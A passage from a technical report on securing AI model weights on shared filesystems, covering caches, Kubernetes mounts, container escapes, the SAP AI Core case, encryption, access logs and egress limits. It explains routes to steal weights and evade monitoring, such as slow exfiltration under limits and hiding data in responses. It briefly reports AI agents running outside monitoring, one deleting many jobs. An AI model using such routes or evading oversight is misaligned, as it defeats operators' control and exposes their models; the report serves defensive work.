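The S3 interface is the better choice if the serving engine can load weights through it, because the workers verify the token and apply the Ranger rules. For Hadoop, the operator turns on the Ranger check in the client's configuration, so somebody who controls the client may be able to turn it off. Using the S3 interface helps only if the operator also removes the FUSE mount, which would otherwise still give unchecked access to the same files.

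Encryption differs as well. Open-source Alluxio doesn't encrypt its own traffic, while Alluxio advertises TLS for data in transit in the enterprise edition.

### Fluid, JuiceFS and Mountpoint for Amazon S3

Fluid, the tool that NetEase Games uses, manages caches on Kubernetes but leaves any check of readers' permissions to the cache. It starts a cache such as Alluxio or JuiceFS and can give that cache a key to the underlying storage from a Kubernetes Secret, an object meant for passwords and keys.

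JuiceFS keeps file names and permissions in a database and file contents in an object store. On an ordinary mount, the client machine's kernel checks the reader's UID against the file's permissions, so two services with different accounts can stop each other from reading their models. But the client reads the object store directly, using a key that it normally gets from the database. Root on that machine can bypass the UID check and take the key.

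Amazon's Mountpoint for S3 presents a bucket as a directory. A program on the serving machine holds an AWS credential, and IAM controls which objects that credential can read. By default, only the user who started the program can use the mount, as with Alluxio.

| System | Who holds the store credential | Who checks the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source Alluxio | The cache servers | The master, using the FUSE program's name |
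| Fluid | Kubernetes and the cache it starts | The cache it starts |
| JuiceFS | Every client | The client's kernel, using the reader's UID |
| Mountpoint for Amazon S3 | The mount program on each machine | The client's kernel; IAM checks only the credential |

JuiceFS protects best against an intruder without root, but if the intruder has root, the protection from all four depends on the scope of the credential. JindoFS has a different gap. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Manage JindoFS permissions*, it supports Ranger rules in both block storage mode and cache mode, but Unix permissions only in block storage mode.

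### One cache and one credential per model

For the invented fleet, the safest arrangement is 12 caches, each with a read-only credential for one model's directory in the bucket. Someone with root on a machine that serves `model-01` could then fetch only that model. The other caches' networks should refuse connections from that machine, because SIMPLE would accept any username it sent.

Giving each directory its own key within one shared Alluxio cluster is easier but achieves less. It prevents a mistake in one mount from exposing another model. But the shared workers still need all 12 keys, so an intruder who controls a worker can probably use them all.

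Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Alluxio can use AWS's AssumeRole service to exchange a permanent key for temporary ones that AWS renews automatically, but the permanent key stays on the cache servers, where an intruder can steal it instead. The web identity method is better because a Kubernetes workload exchanges its own identity token for a temporary credential and has no permanent AWS key. Each model's cache can have a separate identity and role.

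Limiting what a credential can read matters more than limiting how long it lasts. A one-hour credential used at 1 GB/s can download 3.6 TB, or three of the fleet's models, and an intruder who stays on the machine can keep obtaining new credentials. Expiry mainly stops someone who has copied a credential and then lost access to the machine.

Splitting the cache by model doesn't lower the hit rate, the share of reads that the cache can answer, if there is room for every model. Twelve 1 TB caches hold the same data as one 12 TB cache. The hit rate can fall when space is short. Suppose there is only 6 TB for twelve 1 TB models, and six of them account for 90% of loads. A shared cache could hold those six and serve 90% of the data from its own disks. Twelve 0.5 TB caches could each hold half a model, for a hit rate of at most 50%. The rate could be close to zero if every load reads the files in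 the same order and each cache discards the least recently used data first. Giving the six popular models 1 TB each would restore the 90%, but the operator has to predict which models will be popular.

Separate FUSE processes also use more memory. Alluxio's enterprise guide sets a limit of 36 GiB per FUSE process for most production use, and 120 GiB on machines with very fast networks. At 36 GiB per process, four services need 144 GiB if each has its own process, compared with 36 GiB if they share one. Alluxio's *Optimizing AI Model Loading* calls for another 8 processor cores and 8 to 16 GB of memory for faster loading of safetensors files. It also reports up to a threefold speed-up when several services read the same model through one process, which is a reason to run one process per model and share it among the services that use that model. Each machine in the invented fleet serves one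 model at a time, so it needs only one FUSE process either way.

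## From one container to every model on the share

A serving engine usually runs in a container, which can access only the directories that Kubernetes gives it. But the machine it runs on often mounts the whole share, so an intruder who breaks out of the container and gains root on the machine can reach every model. NVIDIA fixed serious flaws in its container software in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and at least two of them allowed such a breakout. In SAP's AI service, researchers reached customers' files without root on any machine, because the shares accepted anyone who could connect to them.

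### How a container gets its files

A container is not a separate computer. Its programs run on the machine's own kernel, which gives them their own list of mounted directories and hides the rest. Suppose a pod in the invented fleet serves `model-01`, and its manifest includes these lines:

```
volumeMounts:
- name: weights
  mountPath: /models
  subPath: model-01
  readOnly: true
```

Here `weights` is a volume that stands for the whole share. Kubernetes sets it up in four steps:

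1. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a machine. An agent called the kubelet, which runs as root on every machine, starts preparing the pod's volumes.
2. A storage driver mounts the share in a directory on the machine.
3. The container runtime, the program that starts containers, creates a bind mount, which makes an existing directory appear at a second path. In this case the directory `model-01` appears inside the container as `/models`.
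4. The runtime gives the container its own root directory and starts the serving engine, which can no longer open the machine's other paths.

The mount from step 2 stays on the machine. An error message in NetApp's *Pod fails to mount PVC using NFS when UserNamespacesSupport is enabled* shows where it normally is:

```
/var/lib/kubelet/pods/<pod>/volumes/kubernetes.io~csi/<volume>/mount/
```

In this example, that directory contains all 12 models, while `/models` in the container has only one.

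The storage server does not help hide the other 11. When the engine reads a file, the machine's kernel sends the request from the machine's address with the engine's UID, so the server can't identify which container made the request. The Lustre Collective warns of the same weakness in Lustre, where isolation between containers is "fully dependent on K8s/Container security".

Without the `subPath` line, as in NVIDIA's Dynamo example, the container can open all 12 directories. Only file permissions then restrict access, and root inside the container can usually bypass them by switching to UID 2001, without escaping the container.

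A flaw in the `subPath` feature, CVE-2021-25741, let a pod read files elsewhere on the machine until Kubernetes fixed it in 2021.

Root on the machine can open the kubelet's directories and therefore every volume of every pod there. It can also mount more of the share if the storage server permits it. The table shows how many of the 12 models an intruder could read over AUTH_SYS, assuming that network rules stop containers from contacting the storage server directly:

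| What the machine mounts | What the server lets the machine mount | Root inside the container | Root on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole share, no `subPath` | All models | 12 | 12 |
| Whole share, with `subPath` | All models | 1 | 12 |
| `model-01` only | All models | 1 | 12, after another mount |
| `model-01` only | `model-01` only | 1 | 1 |

Operators should therefore define a separate Kubernetes volume for each model and also limit what each machine can access on the server, using one of the exports, nodemaps or access points described earlier. Separate volumes alone help only against mistakes and intruders who are still inside the container.

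### Who has root on a serving machine

More people and programs have root on a serving machine than its list of administrators suggests:

- Engineers who maintain the machines can usually log in and become root. An intruder who steals one engineer's credentials gets the same access, often on the whole fleet.
- Anyone who can create pods without restrictions can create one with full access to the machine's files. A deployment pipeline with that right effectively has root on all 1,200 machines, although nobody logs in to them.
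- Helper containers often run with special privileges. They include storage drivers, GPU setup tools and some monitoring agents. Kubernetes' *KEP-127*, the design proposal for user namespaces, gives the example of an application that needs the powerful `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` right to mount a FUSE filesystem, as many caching layers do.
- An intruder can start with an ordinary program in a container and break out through a flaw in the kernel or the container software.

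The same helper container image typically runs on every machine, so anyone who can put a malicious version in the company's image store may gain root on all of them at the next update.

A breakout gives an intruder the most power when the container runs as root. Kubernetes (2026) points out in its version 1.36 announcement that the kernel treats root in an ordinary container as root on the machine. Security measures around the container restrict what that user can do but don't change its identity, so a process that escapes through a kernel flaw or a badly configured mount has root on the machine.

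In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were still exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for four years. The Taiwanese news site iThome lists the warning on *容器逃逸*, its page on container escapes.

### Flaws in NVIDIA's container software

A container can't normally use the machine's GPUs. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects the two when a container starts, and some of its code has to run with root privileges on the machine while it handles files and settings that come from the container's image. Three flaws in this code stand out:

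| Flaw | Cause | Affected versions | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | The toolkit checked something that an attacker could change before the toolkit used it | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, but the fix was incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A setup program with root privileges accepted settings from the container's image | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Another gap between a check and its use | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

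The first flaw, which Wiz reported to NVIDIA, could give a container access to the machine's filesystem, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024). The Stack's *Critical NVIDIA container bug is an ‘old school’ risk to AI workloads* says the flaw could ultimately lead to full root access on the machine. NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 of the toolkit on 25 September 2024, 26 days after the report. iThome reported in February 2025 that this update fixed only part of the problem, so operators who had installed nothing newer were still exposed to the rest, which is tracked as CVE-2025-23359.

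Wiz also found the 2025 flaw and presented it at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. Like the first, the flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 and gave a malicious container root access to the machine. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* notes that a vulnerable machine can be attacked even if it isn't reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside a container image. Operators who can't update immediately can turn off the faulty setup step.

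The flaw also affects the NVIDIA GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. Wiz lists versions up to 25.3.1 as affected, while TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) lists them only up to 25.3.0. It is safer to treat 25.3.1 as vulnerable, or to check which toolkit version is installed.

These two flaws matter most to cloud services whose customers bring their own containers, because the attacker needs a specially prepared image. An intruder who has taken over a running serving engine can't use them directly, since the faulty code runs while a container is starting. A company that runs only its own images is exposed mainly through people or systems that can alter those images or start new containers. However, the researchers in the SAP case gained the ability to alter images.

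Less is public about the 2026 flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists a 1 July publication date and a score of 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* rates the attack as difficult but possible for someone with few privileges, and its scoring indicates that damage can extend beyond the toolkit. Neither description mentions a container escape, but an operator should assume one is possible. Red Hat offers no workaround, so the remedy is to install 1.19.1.

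### GPU drivers and the NHN Cloud attack

The GPU driver is another route out of a container, because programs in the container have to communicate with it and it runs partly in the machine's kernel. NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, announced on 6 December 2026 that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver. The attackers had broken into containers in the company's Gwangju region and installed malware.

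The attackers also compromised a hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). NHN Cloud found signs that some customers' machines on that hypervisor had communicated with outside systems. The first recorded attempt was on 29 November, and the company is still working out when the attackers got in.

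Accounts of the damage differ. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit*, reports that NHN Cloud says nobody stole any data. According to ThreatRoundup, the company has not confirmed that personal data left its systems, but it is sending leak notices to affected customers. ThreatRoundup's more cautious account seems the better one to rely on while the investigation is still open.

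NHN Cloud hasn't named the flaws. Five serious flaws in NVIDIA's driver became public on 30 September, and most of them could let an attacker run code and gain privileges, but it is unknown whether the attackers used any of them. The reports don't mention model weights or a shared filesystem, but the case shows that attackers are using GPU drivers to get past containers, which the toolkit research had only shown to be possible.

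Researchers have also attacked the GPU's memory. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, August 2026) described an attack that gained root on a machine with an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Rowhammer attacks access some memory cells so often that bits change in neighbouring ones, and GPUThor works even when the card's error correction is on. Large models usually run on GPUs such as the H100, which have a different type of memory, so the result doesn't show that those GPUs are vulnerable.

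### The SAP AI Core case

SAP AI Core is a cloud service on which companies train and run their own AI models. Researchers from Wiz examined it as an ordinary customer and reported their findings to SAP in January 2024. According to Kovacs in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access*, basic permissions on the platform were enough to exploit the vulnerabilities.

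A customer could submit a training job, which SAP ran in a pod on its own Kubernetes cluster. Because the service exists to run customers' programs, the researchers could run any program they liked without exploiting a flaw. SAP relied on two barriers to contain these programs. An admission controller, which checks each new pod against a set of rules, rejected pods requesting dangerous privileges such as running as root. A proxy inside each pod blocked most of its network traffic.

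The first barrier had a gap that defeated the second. The controller refused UID 0 but allowed every other UID, including the one that belonged to the proxy. The network rules exempted the proxy's own traffic, so a customer's program that ran under the proxy's UID could connect to SAP's internal network. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes what the researchers found there:

| Internal service | What it gave the researchers |
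|---|---|
| Six EFS filesystems | Customers' files, open to reading and changing |
| A log server | AWS keys, and through them logs from customers' pods |
| A deployment server, read access | Credentials for SAP's stores of container images and software |
| A deployment server, write access | Administrator rights on the whole Kubernetes cluster |

None of the six filesystems required credentials. The researchers used ordinary open-source NFS tools to list the contents and found large amounts of code and training data, with a folder for each customer ID. They did this without root on any SAP machine. Their pod didn't mount these filesystems, so a careful `subPath` in its manifest would have made no difference.

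A weights share set up this way would be open to every pod that could reach its network port, including one running a small monitoring program with no reason to read a model. Strict file modes would add little protection under AUTH_SYS, because a program that constructs its own NFS requests can put any UID in them.

Wiz doesn't report finding model weights on the EFS filesystems. The cluster administrator rights gave broader access and would have let an attacker steal models from other customers' pods, along with their data and the keys to their cloud accounts. These were business customers' models on SAP's platform, and no frontier model was stolen. Wiz says its research compromised no customer data.

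SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the exposed secrets on 16 February 2024, but on 28 February Wiz reported two new flaws that let it bypass the fix. SAP had fixed all the reported flaws by 15 May, 111 days after the first report. Wiz published its account on 17 July.

Wiz sells cloud security products and benefits from alarming findings, but SAP acknowledged these flaws on its website. Wiz blames the outcome on internal services that trusted anyone who could reach them. If the EFS filesystems had required a login through IAM, the researchers would have needed valid AWS credentials with access to them.

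### Network rules for storage ports

On a typical serving machine, the kernel connects to the share, so the serving container doesn't need its own connection. The operator can therefore block containers from reaching port 2049 (NFS) and port 988 (Lustre), and models will still load. If SAP had enforced such a rule outside the pods, the researchers could not have opened the EFS filesystems from their training job.

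The exceptions are containers that contact the storage themselves, such as some caching layers and download jobs. These need their own narrow rule.

SAP's network restriction was weak because part of it ran inside the customer's pod. The rule should be enforced on the host machine or in the network switches, where a program in the pod can't bypass it by choosing a UID. Kubernetes network policies can do this if the cluster's network software supports them. They often don't apply to pods that use the host machine's network connection, so the admission controller should reject that option for ordinary workloads.

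An NFS export list is a poor substitute for these rules. A container's traffic often carries the host machine's address, so the server treats it as coming from an approved client. The Linux server's low-port requirement may not help either, because some container runtimes let ordinary users open low-numbered ports inside a container.

Anyone with root on a serving machine can remove any rule that the machine itself enforces. Rules enforced by the network switches stay in place, but they have to let a serving machine reach the storage it loads from. They can still block build servers, test machines and anything else that never loads a model.

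### Fixed user numbers for each service

SAP's controller blocked only one UID. An operator who stores weights on a share should instead list the UIDs that each service may use. For example, pods for the chat service might be allowed to run only as UID 2001, and pods for the coding service only as UID 2002. If each model's weight files are owned by its service's UID and have mode 0640, neither service can read the other's model, even when both containers mount the whole share.

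The rule must also cover groups. A pod that runs as UID 2001 but can add group 3002 to its credentials can read any file that group 3002 may read. SAP's controller left the group setting open as well. The containers also need to start without root and be unable to gain privileges later. Otherwise, a program could switch to another UID after the check.

Kubernetes' built-in pod security standards are too loose for this purpose. The strictest one rejects root but accepts any other UID, as SAP's controller did, so the operator has to write a custom admission rule for each service.

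This takes very little effort and would stop an intruder who compromises a minor program from reading all the weights. It doesn't help if every service runs under the same account.

### User namespaces

A user namespace lets a program be root inside its container but an unprivileged user on the machine. Kubernetes made this feature generally available in version 1.36, in April 2026. The operator turns it on for a pod by setting `hostUsers` to false.

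The kubelet gives each pod its own block of UIDs on the machine, normally 65,536. In a pod with the first block, root has UID 65,536 on the machine and UID 2001 becomes 67,537. A program that breaks out has only the rights of that high-numbered user. It can't load kernel modules or mount the share, and its UID doesn't match the owner of another pod's files. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* states that the feature has blocked several flaws rated high or critical.

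Strict file modes also matter here. Suppose a program escapes onto a machine that has the share mounted for another pod, and reaches the mounted directory. If it tries to read a weight file as user 67,537, the server will refuse if the file's mode is 0640 but allow the read if it is 0644.

Pods that use a user namespace can't mount NFS volumes. The kernel has to translate the files' UIDs at the mount so that they're correct inside the container, and the Linux NFS client doesn't support this translation. NetApp describes pods that fail to start for this reason. Pods that read weights directly from an NFS share therefore can't use this protection.

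Two partial solutions remain. The machine can copy the model from the share to a local disk formatted with ext4 or XFS, which both support the translation, and the serving pod can mount that copy. This suits fleets that already copy models to local disks for speed. Alternatively, the operator can leave the serving pod as it is and turn on user namespaces for the machine's other pods, such as log collectors, so that fewer programs could escape as root. Lustre isn't on Kubernetes' list of common filesystems that support the translation, so operators who use it should test whether their client does.

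A user namespace also doesn't limit what a program can do with the volumes its own pod mounts. Because the kernel translates the UIDs, file ownership looks the same as before, and a container that can read 12 models without a namespace can still read them with one.

### A virtual machine for each workload

Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between workloads, and recommends adding at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so root inside it isn't root on the physical machine. Kata Containers, for example, runs containers inside virtual machines and works with the usual container runtimes.

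How the virtual machine gets its weights affects what an intruder can read. If it mounts the share itself, it is an ordinary client, and root inside it can do whatever root on a serving machine could do before. The storage server then has to restrict the virtual machine to one model, using a network identity that the virtual machine can't change, as at Uppsala and the Sanger Institute. If the physical machine mounts the share and passes in a single directory, root inside the virtual machine can reach only that directory, and the storage keys stay outside. Passing in a directory is easier to secure, but the extra layer may slow loading, so an operator should time loading a large model this way.

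Virtual machines have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (October 2026) reported a flaw that let a virtual machine read the physical machine's memory. The memory read worked in live sandboxes at Vercel, a web hosting company, but running code on the physical machine worked only in laboratory tests. Reading memory could be enough to steal weights, because a physical machine that mounts the share may have both weight files and storage keys in memory. The NHN Cloud attackers also reached a hypervisor.

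A virtual machine is still a substantial improvement, because an intruder must defeat the hypervisor as well as any container inside. For the most valuable models, it makes sense to add an access limit on the storage server, which keeps working if the intruder gets past the hypervisor.

### Known thefts

Neither the SAP case nor the NHN Cloud case is a confirmed theft of model weights from a shared filesystem. In the SAP case, researchers showed that they could read customers' files and reported it. Attackers did break into NHN Cloud, but it isn't known what they took.

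Even zero confirmed thefts would be weak evidence that shares are safe. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and on the storage server a theft can look like a model load. If each of the 1,200 machines in the invented fleet restarts once a week, the share handles about 171 full model loads a day, and one more would be easy to miss. Under AUTH_SYS, the server's records wouldn't reliably identify the user either.

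A company that notices a theft may not disclose it. Data breach laws mostly cover personal data, which generally doesn't include model weights, and disclosure could alarm customers and investors. The public would probably learn of a theft if the thief posted the weights online, but a competitor or government that wanted to use the model would have good reason to keep them private.

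## Encryption, read records and limits on outgoing traffic

An intruder with root on a serving machine can take the model it serves, because any access rule on the share has to let the machine load that model. Encryption can keep the other models unreadable if their keys are stored elsewhere. Records of file access can reveal unusual reading, and limits on outgoing traffic can slow the transfer of a stolen copy.

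### Where the key is

The value of encryption against this intruder depends on which computer holds the key:

| Where encryption happens | Who holds the key | Whom it stops | Can root on a serving machine see plain weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the server's disks | The storage server or a key service | Someone who removes a disk | Yes, in every file the server returns |
| On the network | Client and server, for each session | Someone listening on the network | Yes, in every file the server returns |
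| On the client | The clients only | Disk thieves, listeners and intruders on the storage server | Yes, for models whose key is on the machine |
| Until the weights reach the GPU | Protected hardware | Root on the serving machine, by design | No, unless the protection fails |

"Encrypted at rest" in a product description usually means that the data is encrypted on the server's disks. Oracle's *Updating File System Encryption* explains that its managed Lustre service does this by default with Oracle-managed keys, and that customers can use their own key instead. In both cases the server decrypts the data before sending it, so an intruder on a client does not need the key to read it.

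Network encryption, whether through TLS, Kerberos or Lustre's shared keys, ends at the client, which decrypts whatever arrives.

### Client-side encryption on Lustre

Lustre clients have been able to encrypt files themselves since release 2.14, according to Whamcloud's *Lustre Client Encryption* (2024). They use fscrypt, an encryption library in the Linux kernel. Buisson (2023), in *Lustre Client Encryption*, describes the main features as finished in 2.15, a release already in wide use. It works like this:

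1. The operator marks an empty directory as encrypted, assigns it a master key, and copies a model into it. fscrypt can't encrypt files that are already in place.
2. For each new file, the client generates a random 16-byte number and combines it with the master key to derive that file's own key.
3. The client encrypts the file's name and contents before sending them, so the servers store only encrypted data.
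4. On a serving machine, a start-up program loads the master key into the kernel. The client then decrypts the weights as they arrive and keeps them unencrypted in the page cache.

In Lustre, only the clients need the master encryption keys, according to Lustre documentation that Simmons posted to a Linux kernel mailing list. Ceph, another shared filesystem, works the same way.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)* states that root "can freely exfiltrate data" protected by any key in use. Data stays protected if its key was absent throughout the attack. The operator of the invented fleet should therefore create 12 master keys and, as with Kerberos keys, give each machine only the key for the model it serves.

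If each model has its own key, someone with root on a `model-01` machine could forge an address listed in another model's nodemap and still get only encrypted files. The best reason to use encryption is that it also protects the files after a break-in on the storage server, which would defeat every export list, nodemap and server-chosen UID.

When an operator moves a machine to another model, restarting it is safer than only removing the old master key from the kernel. Removing that key doesn't remove the keys of files still in use, and decrypted data can stay in freed memory. If an intruder may have copied a master key, the operator has to create a new encrypted directory and copy the model into it, because fscrypt can't change the key of existing files.

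fscrypt doesn't hide file sizes, so anyone who can list the encrypted directory can estimate how large an unreleased model is. It doesn't authenticate file contents either. An intruder on the storage server could damage a weight file without being able to read it, so the serving engine should compare each file with a signed list of checksums.

The kernel's list of filesystems with fscrypt support doesn't include NFS. An NFS operator can instead encrypt each weight file before publishing it, again with one key per model, and have the loading program decrypt it. The loading program then can't map the safetensors file directly into memory, so loading may take longer.

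### Weights that stay encrypted until they reach the GPU

On an ordinary machine, weights pass through main memory unencrypted on their way to the GPU, and root can read them there. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed preventing this with confidential computing, in which hardware protects a program's memory even from the machine's administrator. The share and the operating system would handle only encrypted weights. A key service would release the key only after the hardware had proved that it was genuine and running approved software.

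OpenAI also wanted to encrypt weights for particular groups of GPUs. In the invented fleet, only the 100 or so machines that serve `model-01` could decrypt it, and an intruder who copied all 12 models from the share would be unable to decrypt any of them. This would remove most of the danger of a broad read path without changing the storage system.

The company admitted that the technology was "still nascent" and that similar protection for ordinary processors had a history of vulnerabilities. An intruder could also look for a flaw in the approved software, which has to handle the decrypted weights.

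The hardware has advanced since then. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, dates the first GPU support for confidential computing to 2023. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two designs, one for accelerators with built-in support and one that connects an accelerator to a protected area on the main processor. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends encryption to a whole rack of GPUs. This matters for models too large for one machine.

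Adoption of confidential computing is harder to judge. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 18% of organisations used it in production and 57% were piloting it, but those figures cover all kinds of workload. OpenAI's job advertisement *Hardware Platform Security Architect* mentions a team whose work includes confidential computing on GPUs. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services built on this technology by mid-2027. None of this is evidence that a leading company already protects its main models this way, so operators should assume that root can read whatever a machine loads.

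### What storage servers record

A standard Linux NFS server keeps running totals of requests and bytes, but no history of which client read which file. With NFS version 4, an administrator can see which files each client currently has open. Some commercial storage appliances offer fuller audit logs. Without such logs, the operator can use network switches to count the bytes sent to each machine, which shows how much a machine read but not which model.

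Lustre can record more. Its changelogs, which Buisson (2019), in *Lustre & Security*, describes as an audit facility available since release 2.11, log events on the metadata servers. In simplified form, with invented values, two entries might contain:

```
OPEN         09:14:02   model-01/model-00001-of-00064   2001:3001   10.20.0.17@tcp0
DENIED OPEN  09:16:40   model-07/model-00001-of-00064   2001:3001   10.20.0.17@tcp0
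```

Each entry has the UID, the GID and the client's network identifier. The operator has to turn on the record types for opened files and denied attempts, and register a program to read the log. A nodemap setting controls which clients' activity the servers record, so the operator should check that it is on for every serving group.

A log entry shows that a machine opened a file, but not how much of it the machine read, because file contents don't pass through the metadata servers. Lustre also limits duplicate entries for repeated opens, so the number of entries isn't an exact count of model loads.

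Lustre 2.17 added statistics for each nodemap that show how much data a group of machines has read. The Lustre Collective plots them on a dashboard. With weekly restarts, the 100 machines serving `model-01` read about 14 TB a day. One extra copy adds only 0.6% to the whole fleet's daily reading but 7% to this group's, though ordinary variation could easily hide even that.

### Telling theft from a model load

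Even detailed read records may not distinguish a theft from a model load. If the current model is still in the machine's page cache or on its local disk, the intruder can copy it without using the share, which leaves no record on the storage server. Read records are therefore most useful for protecting the other 11 models.

Some events do stand out, particularly when the operator compares the storage log with the system that assigns models to machines:

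| Event | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|
| A machine opens a model it doesn't serve | The list of assignments is out of date |
| A machine reads a whole model, but no serving engine started | A backup or checksum job |
| One machine reads several models in a row | Repeated reassignment |
| The server denies an attempt to open a weight file | Wrong permissions on a new model |
| Any machine opens a decoy model | A program that indexes the whole share |

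A mismatch between a machine and the model it reads is probably the most useful sign. In the invented fleet, a machine has no legitimate reason to open a second model unless it is switching to it. This sign is much less useful in a fleet where machines switch models every few minutes.

A decoy is a directory of realistic but worthless files. It requires few resources and should cause few false alarms because no service uses it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists decoys among the company's monitoring measures but doesn't specify whether any of them imitate model weights.

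Records also have to cover every machine and every user. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident from Anthropic's own report, in which AI agents outside the company's monitoring ran on a cluster with very sensitive resources. People noticed only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs, damage that an agent only reading files would not have caused.

A fast client can read a whole model within minutes, so even a prompt alert may come too late to prevent the copying. The operator can still stop the theft by cutting off the machine's outgoing traffic, if the copy hasn't already left.

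### How long a copy takes to leave

The time to send a model out is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it takes 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) at 10 Gb/s and 80,000 seconds (about 22 hours) at 100 Mb/s.

| Outgoing limit | One 1 TB model | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 13 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | 27 hours |
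| 100 Mb/s | 22 hours | 11 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 3 years |

A serving machine needs a fast connection to the shared filesystem but usually sends modest amounts of text to users. The operator can therefore keep the storage network fast and limit traffic where it leaves the data centre, on network equipment that someone with root access to a serving machine can't control.

The operator needs to limit total outgoing traffic as well as traffic from each machine. If an intruder controls 100 machines and each may send 100 Mb/s, together they can send 10 Gb/s, which is enough to send out the whole model in 13 minutes.

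That total can't be set lower than user traffic requires. Suppose each of the 1,200 machines generates 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each. The responses alone would need 384 Mb/s, which is enough to carry 1 TB in under six hours. Images and video would need far more. A larger fleet serving the same model would need a higher limit, which would allow the same weights to be copied out faster.

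Compressing the responses would allow a lower limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model shorten its answers and then compressed them using a language model, which reduced them to about 3% of their original size. At that ratio the fleet's responses would need about 12 Mb/s, and sending out 1 TB would take eight days. But users would get shorter answers, and a computer outside the protected network would have to run a language model to decompress them.

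### Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic

Anthropic has published more about limits on outgoing traffic than most companies. It introduced "preliminary" limits (egress bandwidth controls) in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its protections for models that might help people make dangerous weapons. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that, with these controls, the large size of the weights helps the defender. Unusual traffic can trigger a block, and Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would have great difficulty transferring the weights before being detected.

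Anthropic called its limits on outgoing traffic experimental, unlike most of the more than 100 other controls it added. It also reported that, to set the limits, its staff had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks.

The limits on outgoing traffic have stayed in place. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and its April report on Claude Mythos Preview both describe them as making the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Both reports also describe rules that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's control, which a limit on ordinary internet traffic might not cover. The August report still lists the limits among ten security controls. According to ai.rud.is, it redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which.

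Neither the 2025 documents nor the February and April reports give the rate at which outgoing traffic is capped, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Withholding the rate is sensible, but it means the public evidence shows only that Anthropic uses such limits, not how well they work. Anthropic also says ASL-3 is not meant to stop state attackers with new attack methods, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that handle weights.

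In 2025 Anthropic suggested that it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It also planned to run some model-serving systems in isolation "in the near future".

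### What outgoing limits miss

A patient thief can stay below the limit. In the invented fleet, copying the weights at 1% of the 384 Mb/s allowance would take 24 days. If monitoring had a 5% chance of catching the copying each day, the thief would still have a 29% chance of finishing. Operators should also track each machine's total outgoing traffic over weeks and compare it with the number of responses the machine sent.

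Compressing the weights also shortens the transfer. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a sixteenth of its size with little loss of quality. An operator should therefore set outgoing traffic limits for a file much smaller than the one on the share.

Stolen data can also leave inside ordinary responses, where neither the destination nor the volume looks wrong. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model could have produced the responses a machine sends. The paper tests this method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype for its production systems to check whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company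 began signing all its internal token traffic, and the signing has so far exposed one harmless fault.

Limits on outgoing network traffic don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. Encrypting the server's disks protects the data on a stolen one as long as the key is kept elsewhere. It doesn't protect against an attacker with root on a client, or against someone who plugs a portable drive into a serving machine and copies the decrypted files. OpenAI's 2024 proposal would ban devices that can store data from entering or leaving data centres, and require two people for sensitive work. Anthropic added physical security goals to its roadmap in October 2026, as it began to build more data centres of its own.

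## How much each storage layout exposes

The storage layout determines how many models an intruder with root on one serving machine can read. In the invented fleet of 1,200 machines and 12 models, an open share exposes all 12, while three stricter layouts can each limit a theft to one. None of the stricter layouts makes a first theft less likely. They make it harder to reassign a machine to a different model, which is probably the main reason an operator would resist them.

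### Four layouts for the same fleet

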